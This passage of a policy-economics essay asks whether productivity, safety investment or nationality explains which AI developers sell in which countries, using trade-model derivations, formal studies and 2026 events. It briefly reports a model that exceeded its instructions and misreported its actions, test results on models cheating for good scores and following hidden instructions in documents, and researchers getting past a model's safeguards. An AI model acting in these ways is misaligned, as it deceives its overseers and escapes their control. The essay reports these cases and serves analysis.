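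On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, at the same time, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

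The cryptocurrency news site CoinGape says in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* that both models reach OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity and its second-highest level, "high", for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI therefore restricts some high-risk cyber requests and plans to support approved defensive research through Daybreak.

The decision delayed an upgrade everywhere, including in the United States, but OpenAI did not leave any country's market because it did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra. The delay is only partial evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a poor product for the businesses OpenAI wants as customers, so the delay may have served its commercial interests as well as safety. The delay was also short, and GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock-market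 debut.

### Adding permission to the productivity formula

In Melitz and Redding's trade theory, a developer that pays the fixed cost of entering a country is certain to be able to sell there. The extension below drops that assumption. It is a new, unpublished derivation from their formula and has not been tested against data.

Suppose the developer must pay the entry cost before it learns whether the government will let it sell. Let s be its safety spending and λ(s) the chance of permission, which rises with s. Leaving aside the cost of the safety work for now:

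expected profit = λ(s) × B × τ^(1−σ) × φ^(σ−1) − f

The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, with φ for productivity and f for the fixed cost of entry. Setting expected profit to zero gives the new productivity cutoff:

φ* = τ × (f ÷ (λB))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ set to 4 and every other parameter set to 1, the cutoff is 1 when permission is certain. The table shows how the cutoff changes as permission becomes less likely.

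| Chance of permission | Cutoff | Expected profit at φ = 2.0 | Expected profit at φ = 1.4 | Expected profit at φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.74 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.40 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 3.00 | 0.37 | Stays out |
| 0.2 | 1.71 | 0.60 | Stays out | Stays out |

Halving the chance of permission raises the cutoff for entry as much as doubling the fixed cost or halving demand. A list of which developers entered a country therefore cannot show whether safety spending helped them by winning permission, making buyers more willing to pay, or cutting the cost of compliance.

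The effect of uncertainty also depends on when the government decides. If it decides before the developer has spent anything, uncertainty does not change the cutoff, because the developer can wait for the answer. If the chance of permission is 0.5 and the developer must spend a quarter of the entry cost before the decision, the cutoff is 1.08, compared with 1.26 if it must spend the full cost first. A government that wants more suppliers could therefore help weaker developers by deciding early, without relaxing its standards.

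### Why productive developers would spend more on safety

Raising the chance of permission from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 × φ³ to a developer's expected profit, where φ is its productivity. The gain is 0.82 for a developer with productivity of 1.4 and 2.40 for one with productivity of 2.0. The more productive developer will therefore pay more for the same improvement.

How much each developer spends depends on how quickly safety work improves its chance of getting permission. Suppose that chance is λ(s) = s ÷ (1 + s), where s is safety spending, so the first unit raises it to one half and the second to two thirds. A developer that would earn R with permission keeps spending until one more unit adds only one unit of expected earnings, which happens at s = √R − 1. Its expected profit is then (√R − 1)² − f.

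| Productivity | Earnings with permission | Safety spending | Chance of permission | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.74 | Stays out | – | – |
| 1.6 | 4.10 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 2.0 | 8.00 | 1.83 | 0.65 | 2.34 |
| 3.0 | 27.00 | 4.20 | 0.81 | 16.61 |

In this table, more productive developers spend more on safety and are more likely to enter the market, so from the results alone, either productivity or safety spending could explain entry. Separating the two effects would require comparing developers whose safety spending differs for reasons other than productivity, such as a legal duty or the founders' convictions.

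Market access can also increase safety spending. Suppose four identical countries accept the same safety work. A developer with productivity of 2.0 would then spend 4.66 on it instead of 1.83, because each improvement earns returns in all four countries, and the productivity cutoff for entry would fall from 1.59 to 1.31. A developer that sells in many countries thus has more reason to invest in safety than an equally productive one that sells in a few.

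In a 2009 working paper, Juan Carlos Hallak and Jagadeesh Sivadasan modeled firms that differ in both productivity and "caliber", the ability to reach a given quality with less fixed spending. Exports in the model must meet a quality standard, so some small firms export while some larger ones do not, as in their data from India, the United States, Chile and Colombia. If safety works like quality, a developer that is unusually good at safety could enter markets that a more productive one cannot. Its entry would be better evidence that safety affects market access than the entry of even many strong developers with large safety budgets.

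A government may refuse a developer because of its nationality, in which case λ is zero whatever the developer spends, or it may be warier of more capable models. Either could break the link between productivity and access. With σ at 4, doubling productivity multiplies earnings by eight, so the stronger developer still expects to earn more unless the doubling cuts its chance of permission to less than an eighth of what it was, as an outright refusal would.

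The third factor is the developer's own caution. A developer with permission to sell a model must still decide to release it, so the full chance of selling is λ multiplied by the chance that the model passes the developer's tests. Suppose stricter testing raises λ from 0.8 to 0.9 but leads the developer to withhold one model in five. The full chance of selling falls to 0.72, and the cutoff rises from 1.08 to 1.12. More safety spending would then reduce access, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra.

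### Does safety make a model less useful?

The derivation treats safety work as a cost that does not change the model. Two formal studies treat it differently and disagree with each other.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) compares an established company with a newcomer, assuming that safety competes with performance. Each company trains a linear regression, a simple statistical model, on a mix of examples, some labelled for the best performance and others for the safest answer. Each chooses the mix that performs best while keeping safety violations below a limit, beyond which its reputation suffers. The established company faces the stricter limit because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

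The newcomer can therefore label more of its examples for performance and match the established company with less data. It can do so with a finite amount even if the established company has infinitely many examples. When both have finite data:

data the newcomer needs = constant × (established company's data)^c

The exponent c falls in steps as the established company grows. Using an estimate of how quickly language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues put c at 1, then 0.75, then 0. In the middle range, if the established company's data grows tenfold, a newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much data as before. In the last range, further growth in the established company's data no longer raises the newcomer's requirement.

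The advantage shrinks as the newcomer's own limit gets stricter. Each time the performance gap between the two limits halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data at first and about 15 times as much later.

This result implies the opposite effect on market access from the permission route, because pressure for safety weakens the leading developer. Rules that apply only above a computing threshold, like the AI Act's heavier duties, could also weaken it. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that entry would reduce safety, because smaller companies could gain customers by allowing more safety violations.

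The study considers a developer that is new to the industry, not one entering a new country. Foreign newcomers sometimes face scrutiny. South Korea's privacy regulator, for example, questioned DeepSeek in 2025. The study also covers only whether a newcomer can enter, not whether it survives, and assumes that every user picks the model with the best overall performance.

Tsoy models one provider that sells an AI model to several competing firms. The provider chooses its safety investment first. The firms then negotiate fees, decide whether to do safety training of their own, and compete for customers. The firms bear the cost of any accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model. Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never make the model less useful, because training already aims for the most profitable balance of safety and usefulness.

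Competition pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. If it sells by subscription and its customers also do some safety training, then:

provider's investment ÷ best investment for the industry = (provider's bargaining power)^(1/(1−ρ))

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general safety training carries over to customers' tasks. With equal bargaining power (0.5) and ρ at 0.5, the provider invests about a quarter of the best amount. It invests less when it charges per token, as is usual for APIs, than when it sells subscriptions. But its safety work benefits every customer, so at the same values, doubling the number of customer firms quadruples what it spends.

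In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety does not reduce total investment, but an overly strict one can make a provider leave the market. A government could therefore lose suppliers by demanding more safety than they can profitably provide.

Tsoy studies ordinary errors such as toxic language, not catastrophes, and assumes perfect enforcement and a single provider. If customers could tell which model was safer, a real provider that underinvested in safety might lose them to a competitor, which would reduce the shortfall.

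### Speed against safety

In a third study, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms for which winning a race matters more than current sales. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, they assume that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic.

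When more firms race to build AGI, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with more risk. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than benefit it. A catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt a firm even if it dropped out, so it still has a reason to try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of competitors is above or below a critical level. With few competitors, more computing power can improve safety, because each firm has enough for both speed and safeguards. Chip controls could therefore raise the risk by making computing power scarce, or lower it by reducing the number of competitors.

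The firms in the study compete for one prize, not for customers in particular countries, so the study doesn't predict who would sell in Brazil or Japan. It does suggest why developers may spend too little on safety to gain much access from it. If governments opened markets only to developers with good safeguards, firms would have a commercial reason to invest in safeguards even while their competitors raced. If governments instead competed to get the most capable model first, foreign sales would increase the reward for speed.

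The Chicago study also finds that a firm that credibly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was public, but it did not commit the company to caution on its next model.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes when such restraint might last. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a fixed pace. Evenly matched firms can both pause while their capabilities are only a little above the threshold, but they race once the gap is large. Racing remains possible even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain.

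### Measuring safety investment

Safety investment is hard to measure by spending, because developers publish little about what they spend and much of it is hard to classify. For example, an engineer who teaches a model to stay within its instructions improves both its safety and its usefulness. Developers can also rank differently by total spending than by the share of potential earnings they spend. In the calculation above, the developer with productivity of 3.0 spends four times as much on safety as the one with productivity of 1.6, but a smaller share of its potential earnings (16 per cent against 25 per cent).

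Developers' own tests are easier to find. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The company checked its safeguards using jailbreaks from earlier testing and new attacks from its own automated system. These tests are useful evidence about known weaknesses but much weaker evidence about attacks OpenAI did not think of.

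A model can also do better on one safety measure and worse on another. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra behaved better in alignment tests but became harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Test results also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, staying within scope was one of GPT-6 Astra's reported strengths, but by the end of that month OpenAI had shelved its successor for failing to do so.

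Tests by government bodies such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute are more independent, but they cover few models and focus on particular dangers, especially hacking. They also measure how safe a model is rather than how much its developer invested in safety.

Counting published safety policies rewards developers for producing documents, whether or not their systems are safe. Buhl and colleagues report that by late 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four had done so. A framework sets rules for a whole company and need not justify them, whereas a safety case has to argue that a particular system is safe. Outside ratings of developers have the same weakness when they rely on published documents.

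A decision to withhold a model is harder to fake because it costs money, but such decisions are rare and ambiguous. OpenAI's tests found serious faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but its training had also produced them. A developer that tested less might have released the same model without knowing about the faults. Counting incidents has a similar flaw, because a company that looks harder can appear less safe. OpenAI, for example, has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and has said it may uncover more incidents.

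Market access cannot be used to measure a developer's safety. If a developer counts as safe because governments let it in, the claim that safety decides market access is true by definition and cannot be tested.

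## Does productivity or safety investment fit the record better?

No published study seems to have tested whether productivity or safety investment better explains which AI developers sell in which countries. Mosk measured what customers gained from a restricted model, and Akimitsu measured how concentrated each stage of the AI supply chain is, but neither examined why a developer enters a market. Public data on ten developers and the events of 2026 allow a rough test.

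### Ten developers compared

The capability scores below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines nine tests into one index. Version 5 (27 October) uses harder tests than version 4.3 (September), so scores are comparable only within a column. The safety scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). A dash marks a missing figure.

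| Developer | Index v5, October | Index v4.3, September | Price per million output tokens | Safety score, July | UN members served | Weights of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 58 | 53 | $40 | 2.66 | 172 | Closed |
| OpenAI (US) | 57 | 53 | $50 | 2.28 | 185 | Closed |
| Google (US) | 50 | – | – | 2.01 | 184 | Closed |
| Meta (US) | – | 48 | – | 1.32 | – | Closed |
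| Z.ai (China) | 32 | 42 or more | $4.40 | 0.88 | – | Open |
| Alibaba (China) | – | 40 | – | 0.87 | – | Open |
| xAI (US) | – | – | – | 0.65 | – | Closed |
| DeepSeek (China) | 32 | 36 | – | 0.47 | No list in its terms | Open |
| Mistral (France) | – | – | – | 0.33 | No list in its terms | Open |
| Moonshot (China) | 46 | 42 or more | $15 | Not rated | – | Open, though not yet for its newest |

The prices are for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but the scores shown are sometimes for other models. The Claude Fable 5.2 price comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the GPT-6 Astra price from OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

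The capability scores depend heavily on the choice of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leading model on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The lead also changes quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead until Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released days later, scored 62, though the two tie on Epoch AI's index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Developers do not change their country lists every time the lead changes, so one month's score does little to explain why they sell where they do.

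Capability is also only half of productivity, which is quality per dollar of cost. Developers do not publish their costs, but Artificial Analysis reports what customers pay per test task. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 a task, or about 6 points per dollar. GPT-6 Astra scored about 9 points per dollar, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 at $1.27, about 43. OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic on this measure, and it also serves 13 more UN members. But the measure favors cheap settings as much as efficient developers. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at $0.98, or about 36 points per dollar, six times its figure at the highest setting.

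The safety scores partly measure how much a company discloses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire and took the top five places. Answering counted as one of the 37 indicators, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Mistral, which did not answer and came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

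Tests of the models themselves can rank developers in a different order. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks in December 2026. In tests of whether a model cheats to get a good score, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, giving in within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time. Whether Google ranks among the safest or the least safe developers therefore depends on the test and the model.

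### What the correlations can show

A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are no ties, n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a capability score, a safety score and a comparable count of countries served. They rank in that order on both capability and safety, but by number of UN members served the order is OpenAI, Google, Anthropic. The ranks differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the sum of d² is 6, and Spearman's ρ with countries served is 1 − 36 ÷ 24 = −0.5 for both capability and safety.

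That result provides almost no evidence. Three developers can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. The developers also differ little in coverage, since each serves between 89 and 96 per cent of UN members.

The data are slightly better for comparing capability with safety. The correlation is 0.97 across the five developers with both a version 5 score and a safety rating, and 0.99 across the six with a version 4.3 score. The developers with the most capable models also have the best safety ratings, as one would expect if more productive developers have more to gain from safety spending.

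That overlap makes the two explanations very hard to separate. If a regression used both rankings to explain market reach, their 0.97 correlation would make the margin of error on each more than four times as wide as if they were unrelated. Nationality overlaps with both, since every American developer with a version 5 score is ahead of every Chinese one.

Complete data on all ten developers would not help much, because with ten, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A measured correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the data could not show that safety mattered more than productivity unless the difference was very large. Events are more useful because they sometimes change one factor while the others stay the same.

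### What each explanation predicted

| Event | Productivity | Safety investment | Nationality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country lists | A stronger developer sells everywhere a weaker one does | The safest developers reach the most countries | American developers avoid the same adversaries | Seven countries closed to all three, and Anthropic reaches the fewest |
| June 2026 order | The weakest models go first | The worst-protected models go first | Foreigners lose access | Foreigners lost two of the most capable models |
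| End of the order | No prediction | Access returns with better safeguards | Americans get access back first | Vetted US organisations first, then everyone after a new classifier |
| Spread of Chinese models | Good value wins users | Low-rated developers stay small | Customers in rival countries stay away | Wide use through open weights |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Any customer who pays enough gets access | Conduct decides | Ownership decides | Ownership decides |

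The country lists are the most direct test of the productivity theory, which predicts that they should be nested. OpenAI and Google each sell in at least one country that the other leaves out, so neither list contains the other. Anthropic had the highest capability score in October but leaves out eleven UN members where both OpenAI and Google sell.

The theory could still fit the record if entry costs differ between companies, for example because Google already has offices abroad or because Anthropic checks its customers. But if Anthropic serves fewer countries because it is more cautious, a form of safety investment is reducing access to its models.

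### The June order and its end

The June 2026 order to Anthropic fits the productivity explanation badly because it barred foreigners from the company's two strongest models. The theory covers costs that every developer faces, not bans on specific products, so it doesn't explain one of the year's most disruptive barriers.

Anthropic's record as a company also did not protect it from the order. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest score of the nine companies it assessed, based on evidence collected up to 3 June, nine days before the order. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal publisher, Anthropic had let the government preview the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

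Safety explains the decisions about individual models better than productivity does. The government acted after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, and it lifted the order after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the bypass. However, Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models and computing power for tests, security professionals and members of Congress had objected, and a customer had sued. The timing does not show which of these mattered. The Commerce Department also restored the less protected Mythos 5 first, to vetted American organisations, evidently accepting trust in the customer as a substitute for safeguards on the model.

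Capability predicts the government's choice of target better than safety does. Being the best helps a developer win customers in ordinary markets, but in June it drew the government's attention. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon had found, yet those models stayed on sale. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its newest model, and OpenAI kept it to selected partners for 13 days. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), compares this request with the order to Anthropic.

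According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government has since decided on a framework for evaluating frontier models but has not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials clear a new model because its safeguards are good, because it is not dangerous enough to worry them, or for some other reason.

### Wide use with low safety ratings

The safety explanation fits Chinese developers worst. DeepSeek scored 0.47, Alibaba 0.87 and Z.ai 0.88, against 2.28 for OpenAI, and none of the three has published a safety framework. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute lowered DeepSeek's grade from D to F and Z.ai's from D to D-. There is no sign that customers left. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on the routing service OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

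No country is known to have shut out the leading American companies over safety either, even though the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers.

The overall scores may exaggerate the difference that customers notice. A bank that sorts documents with GLM-5.2 has little reason to care about Z.ai's plans for preventing human extinction, an area where the company got an F. On current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and user privacy, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google with a C and well above Meta with a D-. So safety could still matter to buyers as a minimum standard that the popular Chinese models meet.

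Productivity explains the spread of Chinese models better than safety investment does, but only if productivity includes price. In October, the best model with publicly downloadable weights scored 32 on version 5 of the index, behind Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36, so customers who chose Chinese models were not choosing the most capable ones. Many may have chosen them for good value, since GLM-5.2 costs about a ninth as much per output token as Fable 5.2.

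Open release also removes most of the barriers that either explanation relies on. The developer posts a file, and the users or hosting companies who download it pay the local costs. In the formula for the productivity cutoff, a fixed cost of zero gives a cutoff of zero, so even a developer with a weak model can reach every country. No foreign regulator has to approve the download. But the developer gives up revenue, because most people who run the model themselves pay it nothing.

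The effect of open weights is hard to separate from the effect of being Chinese, because the leading American developers keep their best models closed. Gray Swan's tracker does separate them, at least for safety. The open-weight models it covers were generally easier to manipulate than the closed ones, and the most vulnerable was an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which followed hidden instructions 94.3 per cent of the time. The low safety of open models is therefore not limited to Chinese ones.

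Graylin and Rosenwasser consider open release a direct response to American restrictions. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June order, that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Sakana, a Tokyo developer, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Sakana's advertising clearly exploited the order, but the models cannot have been a response to it, because building one takes far longer than a few days.

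### Nationality and alliance

The nationality explanation holds that governments and developers sort companies by country, regardless of productivity or safety. It fits Anthropic's ownership rule exactly. A Chinese-owned logistics firm in Jakarta is barred even if its security is perfect, while an Indonesian-owned competitor with poor security can buy access. Mosk notes that the restriction comes from a private company but, like an export control, allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines.

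It also fits the seven UN members, including China, Russia and Iran, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all exclude. American law fully explains only some of those exclusions, but all seven countries have had hostile relations with the United States for years.

China's market is a harder case. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 generative models had registered with its internet regulator by the end of 2025, none of them from the leading American developers. Since so many passed the safety assessment, it is probably not a high technical barrier. But those American developers are not known to have applied, so their absence does not show that nationality kept them out.

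Nationality is a weaker guide to where Chinese developers can sell. American start-ups run Chinese open-weight models, and the United States had not banned those models by early December 2026. Nationality also does not explain why one American company sells in Ethiopia and another does not.

An explanation based on alliances makes a narrower prediction than one based on nationality. It predicts that friendly foreigners do better than other foreigners. Chicago Policy Review expects Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and a few European countries to get better terms. It also expects the Netherlands to bargain with its lithography machines, Taiwan with its chip factories, and the Gulf states with their capital and energy. In June none of these countries got an exemption.

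The trusted-access programmes fit the alliance explanation better. Anthropic had already opened Project Glasswing to some foreign organisations, and OpenAI's Daybreak serves NATO and several European governments. Time may explain the difference. Officials drafting an emergency order in a day are likely to choose the simplest rule available, whereas companies and governments have time to negotiate over a programme.

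Chicago Policy Review also proposes that allies earn better access by committing to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting and limits on passing models to others. If Washington adopted that approach, safety and alliance would no longer be rival explanations, because a country would need both to get better access.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer's relations with its own government could also decide its access to markets. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Chicago Policy Review. Anthropic lost its contract after refusing unrestricted military use of its models. The government then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, and litigation over the label was still going on in early July, according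 to Mondaq.

The government also proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys for all lawful purposes. The disagreement was therefore about how much say developers should have over military use, although Anthropic was the one that fought over it.

Anthropic's record on military AI was mixed. News organisations reported that American forces had used its technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to an AFP report published by NDTV. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

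If the dispute caused the June order, one would expect the government to restrict only Anthropic, to hold out for concessions on weapons, and to obstruct the company's later models. The public record shows none of this. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a model. The concessions Anthropic announced concerned safeguards, early access and testing. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November without another order.

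The dispute may still explain why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have given it a few more days to fix the bypass. But the companies' situations also differed. Fable 5 was already in public use, and OpenAI could see what had happened to a developer that officials thought uncooperative. The public evidence cannot settle the question, though internal government records could.

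A developer can have good relations with Washington without a good safety record. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract the same size as its competitors' contracts, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Chinese developers depend on their own government too. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although the chip was better than the domestic alternatives.

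### Who gets the strongest capabilities?

Which developers can sell in a country and which customers get the strongest capabilities are separate questions, and the evidence points to different answers.

Most developers can already sell almost everywhere, so productivity and safety investment can explain little of the difference in market access. The main exceptions depend on nationality, as in China, or on a company's own caution, as with Anthropic's shorter list of countries. Productivity probably affects how much a developer sells in a country more than whether it sells there.

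Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, but organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply through one of two verification programmes. Since the developer, underlying model and price are the same, productivity cannot explain this difference in access to the strongest capabilities, but the safeguards can.

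OpenAI similarly sells GPT-6 Cyber, its security model, only to approved security customers, PYMNTS reports. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

These examples support a narrower claim than the original safety explanation. Safeguards widen access to a given model, but there is little evidence that safer companies reach more countries. Even access to the restricted versions depends on more than safeguards. Anthropic's country and ownership rules exclude a hospital in Shenzhen from Mythos 5.2 before any vetting of its security begins, however well it protects its systems.

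### What would overturn each explanation?

The best case for productivity is commercial. Cheap, good models gained users quickly despite poor safety ratings, and the cost of serving a country plausibly explains some of the gaps in companies' lists. This explanation would gain support if a developer expanded its list soon after its costs fell, with no change in the rules. If a developer cut its costs sharply but entered none of the markets it had left out, while a less efficient competitor with similar entry costs sold in them, that would be strong evidence against it.

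Fable and Mythos are the strongest evidence for the safety investment explanation. It would be seriously weakened if Anthropic or the government opened Mythos to the public without better safeguards, or if officials blocked a well-protected model while an equally capable one with weak safeguards stayed on sale. Gray Swan's tracker will also show whether buyers care about safety. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top". If customers keep choosing models that fail the tests badly, safety is probably not why they buy them.

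Congress may provide the clearest test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for regulating frontier models that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator published its reasons, outsiders could compare approved and refused models.

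Such a law would also test the nationality explanation. A model that failed its evaluation would be unavailable in the United States as well as abroad. If foreigners then had the same access as Americans to every approved model, nationality would matter much less than it did in June. If the government kept separate lists of foreign customers even for approved models, safety would not be its only concern. Anthropic could provide a smaller test by admitting a Chinese-owned company that accepted outside inspection, but it has announced no plan to do so.

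Better data on safety may come sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in the autumn, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Audits would measure what developers do more directly than questionnaires can, if the auditors use common standards and publish their findings.

China's planned export licences could show how much the popularity of Chinese models abroad depends on open release. Beijing intends to grant automatic licences to developers who publish the weights of restricted models. If it later withdrew those licences and Chinese models kept spreading through APIs alone, price would be the better explanation for their popularity. If their use abroad fell sharply, being able to download them would have mattered more than price.
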